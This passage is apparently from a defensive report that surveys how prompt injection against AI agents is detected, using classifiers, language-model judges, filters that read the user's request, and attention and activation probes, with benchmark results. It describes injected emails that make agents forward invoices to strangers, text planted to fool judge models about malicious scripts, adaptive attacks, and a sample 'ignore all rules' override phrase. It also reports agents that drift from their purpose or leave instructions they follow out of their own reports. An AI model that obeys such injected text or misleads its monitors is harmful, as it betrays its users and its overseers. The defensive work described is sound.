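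Operators can write their purpose down, for example in an Intent Profile, a structured statement of what one deployed agent is for, what it may do and what it must not do. The detector still has to infer what the operator would have wanted in cases the document does not mention. *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, a Microsoft guide (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), divides the operator's intent into three layers. In its example, a developer builds a travel assistant that plans trips. The company that adopts it narrows its role to helping customers who are going to France, without making bookings. The company's general policies, such as privacy rules, also apply. When these conflict with each other or with the user's request, company policy comes first, then the role, then the developer's design, and finally the user's request.

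A detector that confuses the user's request with the operator's purpose can approve actions that fit only one of them. Copty and colleagues describe an agent built to sort and prioritise email, which should not send replies or delete messages without explicit authorisation, even if the user asks. A detector that checks only the user's request would approve a reply the user asked for. If a stranger's email led Priya's agent to send last year's invoices to a listed address, a detector that checks only the operator's purpose would approve that too, because the action is within the agent's purpose even though Priya never requested it.

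### How "intent" moved from email filters to agents

Older email filters checked senders and links against lists of known threats, and attachments against signatures, which are fixed patterns from known malicious files. The security company Proofpoint (2026) argues in material for its email product that these checks cannot keep up with AI-written messages, which contain no typos and reuse no templates. Tom's email would pass them whoever had written it, because it comes from a real colleague, contains no link and has a genuine invoice attached. To catch it, a filter has to predict what would happen if the reader complied.

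According to Truth in IT, Proofpoint says it moved from "semantic pattern-matching" to intent-based detection when it built language models into its email defences. By October 2026 it was also arguing against filters that look only for unusual behaviour, saying that AI-written fraud no longer shows the familiar signs (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Here "intent" means the purpose of a message and of the person behind it.

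The company then extended the word to AI. In September 2025, Proofpoint (2025) announced protection for AI assistants against targeted attacks. On 17 March 2026, Proofpoint (2026) released a product that applies "intent-based detection" to the behaviour of agents themselves. Six days later, another release (Proofpoint, 2026) quoted an executive on the need to understand "underlying intent" in email that people and agents share. The agent product builds on Proofpoint's purchase of Acuvity and judges something different from what an email filter judges, although Proofpoint's *Intent by Design* presents all this as one progression from people's communications to data and then to AI.

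According to the release of 17 March, the product continuously checks whether AI behaviour fits "the original request, defined policies, and intended purpose". The original request is the user's, the policies and purpose belong mainly to the operator, and the sender's aim is not included. Proofpoint's *The Agent Integrity Framework* (2026) describes the user's intent and the operator's separately. The software records the user's intent when a task begins, so that "summarize this document" and "give me the key points from the attached file" count as the same task. The operator's intent goes into a manifest, a machine-readable statement of the tools, data and behaviour the operator allows.

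Proofpoint argues for judging an agent's actions instead of the content it reads. An instruction on page 17 of a PDF can look like ordinary text, but a search for passwords does not fit a request for a summary. The company calls it "semantic privilege escalation" when an agent uses permissions it has for something outside its task. The argument is sound for the inbox attack on tax documents, but it does not help with a distorted hotel recommendation, because recommending a hotel is the task.

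Zenity, another security vendor, uses the word differently. In *AI Intent Detection*, Wise defines an agent's intent as the goal the agent itself is pursuing at a given moment, and distinguishes this from what the user wants. The agent's memory, context, role, tools and past work all shape this goal, so it can change without any suspicious message. Wise calls this "intent drift" and gives the example of a sales assistant that gradually starts emailing customers outside its region. Each email looks fine, and the problem appears only when someone compares what the agent now does with its documented purpose.

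Wise's definition has an advantage for agents that start work by themselves, for instance whenever a new support ticket arrives. These agents may have no user request to compare with, but they still have a documented purpose. However, software cannot read an agent's goal from a log and has to infer it from behaviour.

Both companies are describing their own products, and neither Proofpoint's release nor Wise's article reports a test of how often the product judges intent correctly. The vocabulary is also still changing. TechRadar's *Every organization has to invest in getting this right* reports that Proofpoint's chief executive now divides the company's strategy into "Defend with Intent", which concerns attackers, and "Access with Intent", which concerns how people and agents use company systems. A buyer who sees "intent-based" on a product page should ask which things the product compares.

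### Four conditions for a secure action

Researchers have tried to specify more precisely what a detector would need to know. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) pointed out in *Contextual Agent Security* that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its contents, why someone wants it deleted and whether the account is for work or personal use. In March 2026, Siu, He and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*.

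Let o be the objective in the user's request. Let H be a function that returns 1 if something serves that objective and 0 if it does not. An action is secure only if four conditions hold at the moment the agent takes it:

1. **Task alignment.** The objective belongs to the set O of objectives that the agent may pursue, and the agent's steps so far serve it: o ∈ O and H(steps, o) = 1.
2. **Action alignment.** The action itself serves the objective: H(action, o) = 1.
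3. **Source authorization.** Every source s of an instruction that led to the action belongs to the set A of authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user. There is one exception, for actions that serve the objective anyway: s ∈ A or H(action, o) = 1.
4. **Data isolation.** Every source s of the information in a tool call has permission to send it to every recipient r: (s, r) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted flows.

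Nobody can compute all of this exactly. To check the third condition, for example, a detector would need to identify which parts of the context caused the action. Siu and colleagues treat such functions as ideals that real detectors approximate, sometimes with a second language model as the judge.

In the invoice example, task alignment holds because Priya's objective is permitted, and action alignment holds because forwarding an invoice serves that objective. Tom's email is not an authenticated source, but the exception in the third condition covers it. Data isolation fails because the firm does not allow invoices to be sent to unlisted addresses.

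The exception is meant to let an agent follow a recipe that the user wants it to use, even though a website with an instruction to bake something at 350°F is not an authenticated source. However, the paper's example of a violation does not fit the formula. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues say that this violates source authorization even though the payment serves the order. But if it serves the order, H(action, o) = 1, and the formula allows it. The third condition can never be the only one to fail, because it fails only when H(action, o) = 0, and in that case action alignment has already failed.

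The position paper that contains the 45 attacker goals, published in July 2026 by most of the same researchers, drops the exception. It counts any command from a source the deployer has not authorised as a violation. This definition covers the payment card and Tom's address, but taken literally it also forbids using the oven temperature unless the deployer has authorised the website. OpenAI's guidance for companies suggests a workable compromise. Untrusted content may influence what an agent does, but should not be enough by itself to authorise a consequential action. The agent could then use the oven temperature freely, but would need confirmation from the user or an approved list before using the card or the new address.

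The July paper also redefines action alignment, measuring each action against whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing, which may no longer be the user's. If an injected instruction has replaced the task, a harmful action can pass this check, and the failure appears under task alignment instead. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a detector has to infer whether the agent's goal has changed, which Siu and colleagues accept requires modelling the agent's intent.

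| Condition | Which intent a detector needs to know |
|---|---|
| Task alignment | What the user asked for and what the operator allows; in the July version, also what the model is now pursuing |
| Action alignment | What the user asked for; in the July version, what the model is now pursuing |
| Source authorization | What the text asks for, whether the model is following it, and whose instructions the operator accepts |
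| Data isolation | What the operator allows, together with records of where information came from |

None of the four conditions depends on the sender's aim, so the detector avoids its hardest task, inferring that aim. Tom and a fraudster using Tom's account would get the same result. The drawback is that all four conditions can hold while the user gets bad advice, for example because a hotel falsely claimed to be quiet.

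### Which intent suits which deployment

Most deployments need more than one of the five, but the tools, the user and the available records usually determine where to start.

- For a filter that protects human readers, start with the sender's aim and what the message asks for. The filter has no recorded task to compare the message with.
- For documents that many different agents will read, start with what the text asks for. Their tasks are unknown when the screening takes place, so legitimate instructions, such as those in a manual, will cause false alarms.
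- For an assistant that acts for one person at a time, compare each action with the user's request, and apply the operator's limits as well. Vague requests such as Priya's make those limits more important.
- For an agent that runs on a schedule or starts by itself, use the operator's purpose, since there may be no user's request.
- For payments and confidential data, let the operator's rules override the user's request, and keep approved recipients on a list that incoming messages cannot change.
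- If the operator can inspect the model's reasoning or internal calculations, add a check on which instructions it is disposed to follow. This can help when the same action could have come from either the user or a stranger.
- For an agent that only summarises, ranks or recommends, look at the sender's aim and check important claims against independent sources. A comparison with the user's request will reveal little.

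## Screening content before the agent reads it

A content screen examines an email, web page or document and decides whether to let the agent read it. It mostly judges the requests in the text, because the agent has not yet acted and the user may not have requested anything. If the screen removes an injected instruction, the model never reads it and so cannot follow it.

The screen has to check email before delivery. Robb (2025) points out in *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* that some people set up agents to sort or acknowledge messages on arrival. A check ten minutes later may therefore come too late. Suppose a supplier emails Priya, whose agent reads her inbox. Before the message arrives, the screen extracts the text, splits it into pieces, scores each piece, and combines the scores, then delivers, cleans or holds the message.

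### How a screen handles one email

An email usually contains more text than its recipient sees. Besides headers and metadata, many messages contain the body twice, once as HTML and once as plain text. Daniel Rapp, Proofpoint's chief AI and data officer, told Robb that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. Priya's mail program might show her the HTML while her agent receives the plain text. The screen has to check both versions, along with any attachments and text too small or too pale for a person to notice.

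Formatting code can cause false alarms, so it helps to remove it before screening. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) stripped the markup from harmless README files (the introductory pages of software projects), and the share that the detector PIGuard wrongly flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. The clean-up must keep any words inside the markup that the agent will read.

The next step is to split the text, because small detectors can process only a limited amount at once. Prompt Guard 2, for example, takes 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. If the software cuts off the rest, the end of a long email goes unscreened. Overlapping the pieces reduces the risk of cutting an instruction in half. Sheltron, another detector in Liu's test, reads 1,024 tokens at a time and starts a new piece every 768.

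The screen then scores each piece. Developers can have the score predict whether the piece contains an injection or whether the injection would succeed, and the first is usually more practical. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analysed data from a public Microsoft challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second succeeded completely, so a screen that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time without detecting anything.

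One injected sentence is enough for an attack, so the simplest way to combine the scores is to take the highest. This makes false alarms more likely for long messages. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the pieces are independent, a harmless message of ten pieces has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 9.6%. Developers should therefore choose the threshold by testing whole messages.

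Finally, the screen delivers the message whole, delivers it without the suspicious passage, or holds it for someone to review. Removing a passage lets the agent use the rest, but it changes what the sender wrote. With an order or a contract, it is safer to remove the passage only from the agent's copy and leave Priya's unchanged.

Proofpoint screens messages in transit. Rapp told Robb that this makes speed and efficiency critical, so the company uses models much smaller than those behind ChatGPT. It updates them every couple of days using the last few hundred million emails it has processed, which should help with new kinds of attack, but Robb's article gives no detection rates. ITPro's *Proofpoint touts the benefits of having smaller models in its cybersecurity tools* reports that Rapp had defended small models at a company event in 2024, arguing that a model for detecting deceptive language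 doesn't need to know Shakespeare because attackers "really aren't quoting Hamlet". Proofpoint also checks messages after delivery, for threats that only become apparent later, and covers internal mail.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score or a label, such as "benign" or "malicious". It doesn't generate text, so it runs quickly and uses little compute. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 are built on DeBERTa, a family of small language models.

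Li and Liu (2024) developed PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard. Their paper, *InjecGuard*, found that earlier classifiers often relied on single words. For example, a classifier from the company Protect AI flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because it contained "ignore".

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this kind of over-defence. They looked for words that were much more prominent in known attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, split equally between those with one, two and three of these words. Protect AI's classifier wrongly flagged 43% of the texts, and the first version of Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 99%.

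To train PIGuard, Li and Liu used about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks, nearly all from public datasets. They fed the trained model every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the model flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged words, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text.

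The NotInject result probably overstates PIGuard's performance, because the same model, with the same prompt, wrote both the test and the extra training texts. The test can still expose a weakness that an overall average can hide, and *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports NotInject results separately for this reason. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that scored over 0.98 on F1, a measure combining precision and recall, when tested on data similar to its training data. But the detector blocked about a third of harmless security-related texts from other sources.

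Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, it flags only text that contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta found this label too broad to be useful. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that broad detection caused too many false alarms when the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's goals.

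Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public data, synthetic attacks and material from its own attempts to defeat earlier versions. An added penalty during training reduces false alarms on unfamiliar text. The larger of the two models, with 86 million parameters, takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU, and the smaller, with 22 million, takes 19 milliseconds. On Meta's private English test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller caught 88.7%, compared with 21.2% for the first version of Prompt Guard.

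Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied the larger model to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten agents. It would have cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility would have fallen only from 47.7% to 47.0%. They warn that these runs contained a narrow class of attack.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Prompt Guard 2's effectiveness depended heavily on the type of attack. They tested it on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool results with injected instructions, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The classifier cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% when the injected text explicitly demanded that the agent ignore its earlier instructions, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when the text made a plain request. This fits the model's stated scope, but a buyer who read only "detects prompt injection" might expect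 it to stop plain requests too.

In October 2026 Liu compared 15 classifiers on text that an agent's tools would return in AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Software first made the correct tool calls for each task, with no model or attack involved, so every result was harmless. It then repeated the calls with injected text in place. The table shows four of the classifiers, with false alarms at each classifier's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless results.

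| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool result that merely confirmed a new password. One false alarm can stop a whole task, so the share of tasks affected is about twice the share of results flagged. PIGuard did much better on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of them, but its training data included similar BIPIA material.

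Horizon-Labs is a 2026 classifier trained on documents and tool results that contain planted instructions. Anyone choosing a classifier now should consider models of this kind as well as the better-known ones, and test them on results from their own agent's tools. Liu used only published attacks and expects adaptive attacks to lower every detection rate in the study.

### A language model as judge and editor

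A developer can also use a general-purpose language model to look for injections, without training it to do so. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected text. Ordinary software then finds that passage in the original, removes it and gives the rest to the agent. Since the model may not copy the text exactly, the software searches for the same words in the same order, whatever comes between them.

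Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo in July 2025. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero. Utility under attack rose from 64% to 72%, because the agent could continue with the user's task once the injected text was gone.

Detection accuracy depended heavily on the model and, for an older model, on the prompt. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated results when the prompt used the term "prompt injection" without defining it. Adding a definition reduced this to 16% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, flagged 63% of clean results when it answered immediately and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

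This approach requires no training, but it adds a call to a large language model for every tool result. When Li and Liu used GPT-4o as a detector in 2024, it took 7.9 seconds per text, about 500 times as long as PIGuard. Newer models may be faster, but a delay of several seconds is hard to accept in a mail gateway. It is more practical to run a small classifier on every message and use the large model only for uncertain cases.

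### Filters that also read the user's request

DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, takes the user's request and the text that the agent is about to read, and returns a cleaned copy of the text. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The training data came from Alpaca, a public collection of requests, some of which come with text to work on. Let u₁ be one request and x₁ its text, and let u₂ and x₂ be a request and text from another example. To simulate an attack, the researchers inserted the second pair into the first text. The model then had to recover the original:

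input: (u₁, x₁ + u₂ + x₂) → correct output: x₁

Training maximised the probability of the correct output, x₁, by minimising −log p(x₁ | u₁, x₁ + u₂ + x₂). The inserted material appeared at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random point in the rest. A quarter of the training examples contained no injection, so that the model would also learn to copy clean text unchanged.

The inserted requests were ordinary ones from the same collection, so DataFilter learned to remove instructions that do not belong to the user's task, whether or not anyone meant harm. It needs the user's request to do this. An earlier version that lacked the request stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including useful ones.

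Tools often return structured records in JSON format, and rewriting a whole record can break it, so the software filters each field separately and then rebuilds the record. Developers have to supply a short version of the user's request, because DataFilter works poorly with very long prompts. Wang and colleagues estimated from typical prices and speeds that DataFilter would add about half a second and $0.0005 to a task that GPT-5.1 completes in 14 seconds.

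They also compared all three kinds of screen on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The third column shows the worst result among four fixed attacks. The last column shows the result for an adaptive attack, in which a language model was given full information about the defence and repeatedly revised the injected text.

| Screen | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate, fixed attacks | Attack success rate, adaptive attack |
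|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter has the best figures in every column, but they come from its own developers. The developers had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code was not available, and they changed the prompt. In their version, the judge sometimes removed harmless content, which reduced utility. The ten-point loss for Prompt Guard 2 is also much larger than in the tests by Meta and Liu, so it may partly reflect how DataFilter's developers set it up.

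The adaptive results matter most to a buyer. Shi and colleagues had tested PromptArmor against a different automated attack that adjusted to it, and only 0.34% of attempts succeeded. A low success rate against one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense will stop another. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker with full knowledge unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

### What a screen cannot know without the task

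Suppose the supplier's email to Priya includes the sentence "Please send the signed order form to the address below." If she later asks her agent to summarize the email, the agent should not send anything, but if she asks it to do what the supplier needs, sending the form may be right. The mail gateway has to screen the email before she has made either request.

The gateway may also lack information about which tools the agent has. The same sentence matters less if the agent can read mail but cannot send it. *SpanGuard* (2026) treats finding an instruction and deciding whether it is authorised as separate problems. A gateway can try to find instructions, but it often lacks the information needed to decide whether they are authorised.

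A filter like DataFilter has to run later, when the agent opens the message as part of a task. An operator can combine the two by running a classifier before delivery to look for explicit override attempts, then a filter that uses the request when the agent reads the message.

Adding the request to an existing classifier's input may not work. Liu tried this with Sheltron, which has an input for trusted text but no documented support for this use. Sheltron then flagged 26.0% of harmless AgentDojo results, up from 10.6%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results, it caught 9.0% of injections, down from 20.1%.

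Liu also gave the user's request to two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and asked them whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At the same false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, less than the best classifiers. On BIPIA, one of the models caught only 1% of the injections that would change how the assistant answered the user's own question. A developer worried about distorted advice also has to ask the model whether the text tries to distort the answer, and then check how many more false alarms result.

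### When hostile text misleads the judge

A language-model judge has to read the text it is checking, so an attacker can include instructions for the judge as well as the agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own language-model check and recommend scanning its input with Prompt Guard first. That helps only with attacks that Prompt Guard recognises.

A classifier that makes a mistake returns a wrong score, but a language model may also write a convincing explanation of why a malicious file is harmless. An analyst who reads the explanation instead of the file may then close the case.

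Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, encountered an attempt of this kind in March 2026, when its researchers found scripts containing text aimed at the AI models that check them for abuse. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), published on 29 April, reports a test in which the researchers added similar text to 100 scripts that they already knew to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven models, ranging from cheap to flagship, to classify the scripts, making 18,400 calls in total.

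Without the added text, the models flagged an average of 67.3% of the scripts. With it, the average fell as low as 53.3% or rose as high as 99%, depending on the amount. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

File size had a larger effect. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without the added text. The large and small files were different scripts, so size may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' limits. Every script was malicious, so the study measures recall but not how many harmless scripts the models would have flagged.

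Some flagship models returned garbled text or refused to answer under the most extreme conditions. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its analysis of detection rates, but a working screen must handle them. If the software blocks a file only when the answer is "malicious", a missing verdict lets the file through. It is safer to hold the file and tell the analyst that the check failed. Cloudflare also recommends asking the model about a specific kind of abuse, such as phishing, rather than whether a script is abusive in general.

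## Reading the model's own response to the content

A content screen flags an injected instruction even if the agent would have ignored it. The detectors in this section look only for signs that the model is about to follow an instruction from untrusted content. These signs can appear in the model's written reasoning or in the numbers it computes while processing the text.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* that the model's response to an injected instruction is what matters in the end, because the attack fails on its own if the model ignores the instruction. They give the example of an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework. A screen may flag the email because it contains instructions, but an agent that only summarises the email never acts on them.

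### IntentGuard: making the model list its instructions

Kang and colleagues developed IntentGuard for models that reason in writing before they act. It labels each part of the context as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest case, the system prompt and the user's request are trusted, and everything that tools return is untrusted.

Suppose Priya asks her agent to summarise the supplier's email that requests a signed order form. IntentGuard works as follows.

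1. **List the instructions.** The software writes the opening of the model's reasoning, which announces that the model will first repeat the instructions it needs to follow. The model continues from there and produces a list. When it reaches the end of its reasoning, the software adds another sentence that makes it revise the list, because it may have changed course in the meantime. If the model is about to obey the supplier, the list should include both "summarise the email" and "send the signed order form".
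2. **Trace each one to its source.** The software compares each listed instruction with overlapping stretches of the context and measures how many words they share, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 or more marks a stretch as the source. Here the order form leads back to the supplier's email.
3. **Alert or mask.** If an instruction comes from an untrusted part, the software either asks the user to confirm it (alert mode) or hides the matching text and runs the model again (recovery mode).

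The prompt also includes an example in which a malicious instruction is missing from the opening list but appears in the revised closing list. This encourages the model to report a late change of plan. Against an adaptive attack on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was about 30% with only the opening list, just under 20% with only the closing list, and under 10% with both.

Counting shared words worked about as well as comparing meanings with a separate model, and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.27. Counting words is probably enough because the model repeats the instructions almost word for word.

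The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, against the study's strongest adaptive attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text. Mind2Web tests agents that operate websites. The baseline, PromptArmor, also used Qwen3-32B as its judge.

| Test | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 72.3% | 46.4% |
| AgentDojo | PromptArmor | 65.9% | 43.2% |
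| AgentDojo | IntentGuard | 9.2% | 68.7% |
| Mind2Web | None | 100% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | PromptArmor | 67.2% | 35.4% |
| Mind2Web | IntentGuard | 8.5% | 69.5% |

On gpt-oss-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, IntentGuard lowered the attack success rate on Mind2Web from 72.6% to 10.9%.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on tasks without attacks and reduced utility on those tasks in only one setting, from 84% to 81%. But PromptArmor raised no false alarms on them either, so the tasks may have contained little that could trigger one. IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, which is a problem if a user wants the agent to work through the to-do items in an email. Kang and colleagues say the user should explicitly mark such an email as trusted.

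The method can also help with distorted advice if the cause is an injected instruction, such as one to rank a hotel first, but a false claim would not appear on the list.

### How complete is the list?

IntentGuard depends on the model reporting what it is about to do. Kang and colleagues tested these reports by comparing the lists with what the agent did, again with Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo under the adaptive attack. They counted both the users' instructions and the injected ones.

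| | Listed | Not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 19.3% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Not followed | 5.3% | 64.5% | 69.8% |

Kang and colleagues emphasise that the model's list matched its behaviour for 83.8% of instructions. Most of that agreement comes from instructions that the model neither listed nor followed. Of the instructions it did follow, 36% (10.9 out of 30.2) were missing from the list.

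The list was much more reliable about the instructions it did contain. The agent carried out 78% of them, and tried to carry out the rest but failed to use the tool correctly. A stranger's instruction on the list is therefore a good reason to intervene, though the agent may also follow instructions that aren't listed.

The 9.2% attack success rate in the same setting is a better guide to how many attacks IntentGuard missed than the 36%, because the 36% also covers users' own instructions, which can be left off the list without harm. The adaptive attack also took the model's reasoning into account, so lists may be more complete in ordinary use. Still, the list may not include everything the agent is about to do, so an operator needs a separate check on the tool calls.

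### Signals inside the model

Other detectors use the model's internal signals instead of the text it writes. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through many layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The software that runs the model can record both the activations and the attention. Many of these signals are available as soon as the model has processed the context, so a detector can use them before the model writes a tool call.

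#### Attention

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at the last token before the model's reply. Normally, some heads direct much of that token's attention to the original instruction. When the content contained an injection, attention in those heads shifted towards the injected text. For each head, the published code computes:

focus score = attention to the request ÷ (attention to the request + attention to the content)

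If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the user's request and 0.1 to an email, the score is 0.75. If an injection reverses the two amounts, the score falls to 0.25.

Only some heads react this way. To find them, Hung and colleagues added a simple injection to each of 30 ordinary sentences. They kept a head only if its scores with and without the injection were far apart relative to their normal variation. Attention Tracker averages these heads' scores without an additional run of the model and flags the content if the average is too low.

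*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a detector that uses attention to locate the injected passage. It scores each token of the content and removes the suspicious stretch, so the agent can carry on with the rest. Because it uses attention from the tokens of the model's response, the model has to start replying before the detector can work.

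#### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h contains the activations for one token at one layer, w and b are the parameters the probe learns, and p is the estimated probability of, for example, an injection.

*PIShield* (2025) applies a linear classifier to the model's internal representation of the prompt's last token, at a layer where clean and injected prompts are easy to separate. The classifier needs labelled training examples and may flag legitimate instructions in the content.

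*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar probes trained on agents that use tools. The probes predict exposure, meaning that the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. Because a probe can learn accidental features of its training data, the researchers tested the probes on environments, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers used scores from the same test to choose which layer to report.

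#### Role confusion

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's activations reflect the markers that separate user text from tool results. They placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, including user and tool, and trained a probe to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

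Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to real user messages. With the correct markers, the probes classified the messages as user text. When the researchers marked the same messages as tool results, the probes still assigned them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, across four models. The style of the text affected the activations more than its label did.

The same measure was associated with whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injected commands that the probe scored as least like user text succeeded 2% of the time, while those it scored as most like user text succeeded 70% of the time.

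### Detecting an injection and detecting its success

These methods all produce a score for prompt injection, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five of them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls in the same format for each model. Each prompt contained a task and a clearly separated piece of external content. Another language model judged whether each response followed the injected instruction. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

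They then calculated the AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, using the same controls for both. In the table, J-Lens is an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model might later produce. The role measure shows how closely the model's internal representation of the content resembles that of a system prompt.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
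|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role measure | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

An overall score can hide this difference. With Qwen, 40% of the attacks succeeded, so Attention Tracker's overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691, or about 0.794. PIShield's is almost the same, at 0.793, although Attention Tracker is much better at finding the attacks that work.

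#### Why Attention Tracker and PIShield disagree

PIShield learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones. A blatant injection, such as a sudden demand to ignore all rules and reveal the system prompt, is easy to distinguish from normal content and easy for a well-trained model to refuse. A subtler request that fits its surroundings may be harder for PIShield to detect and still influence the response.

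Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the untrusted text just before it replies. The model has to use that text to obey it, so the signal is closer to the attack's effect. Gupta and Tembey describe the difference as one between recognising an attack and being influenced by it.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so Attention Tracker may have reacted partly to the added wording. This is less likely on Qwen, where they made up only 53 of 800.

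In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction more directly. They trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it, both using attention. Across six models and four text tasks, including translation and summarisation, the first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe.

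BASIS rejects content only if both probes raise an alert. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified texts as positive or negative. With the most basic prompt, it resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A detector that looked only for injections rejected all 322, so the user got no answer even though the model would have given a correct one. BASIS rejected 12.4% of those 322, and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. With the two most protective prompts, none of the 500 attacks succeeded, so every rejection was unnecessary.

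However, a wrong prediction lets a real attack through. When an adaptive attack targeted the second probe, on a different prompt, the share of successful attacks that BASIS caught fell from 94% to 73%, and the attack success rate with the defence in place rose from 0.6% to 24%. That test used only 50 attacks, and the attacker could see the probe's scores.

#### From single prompts to agents

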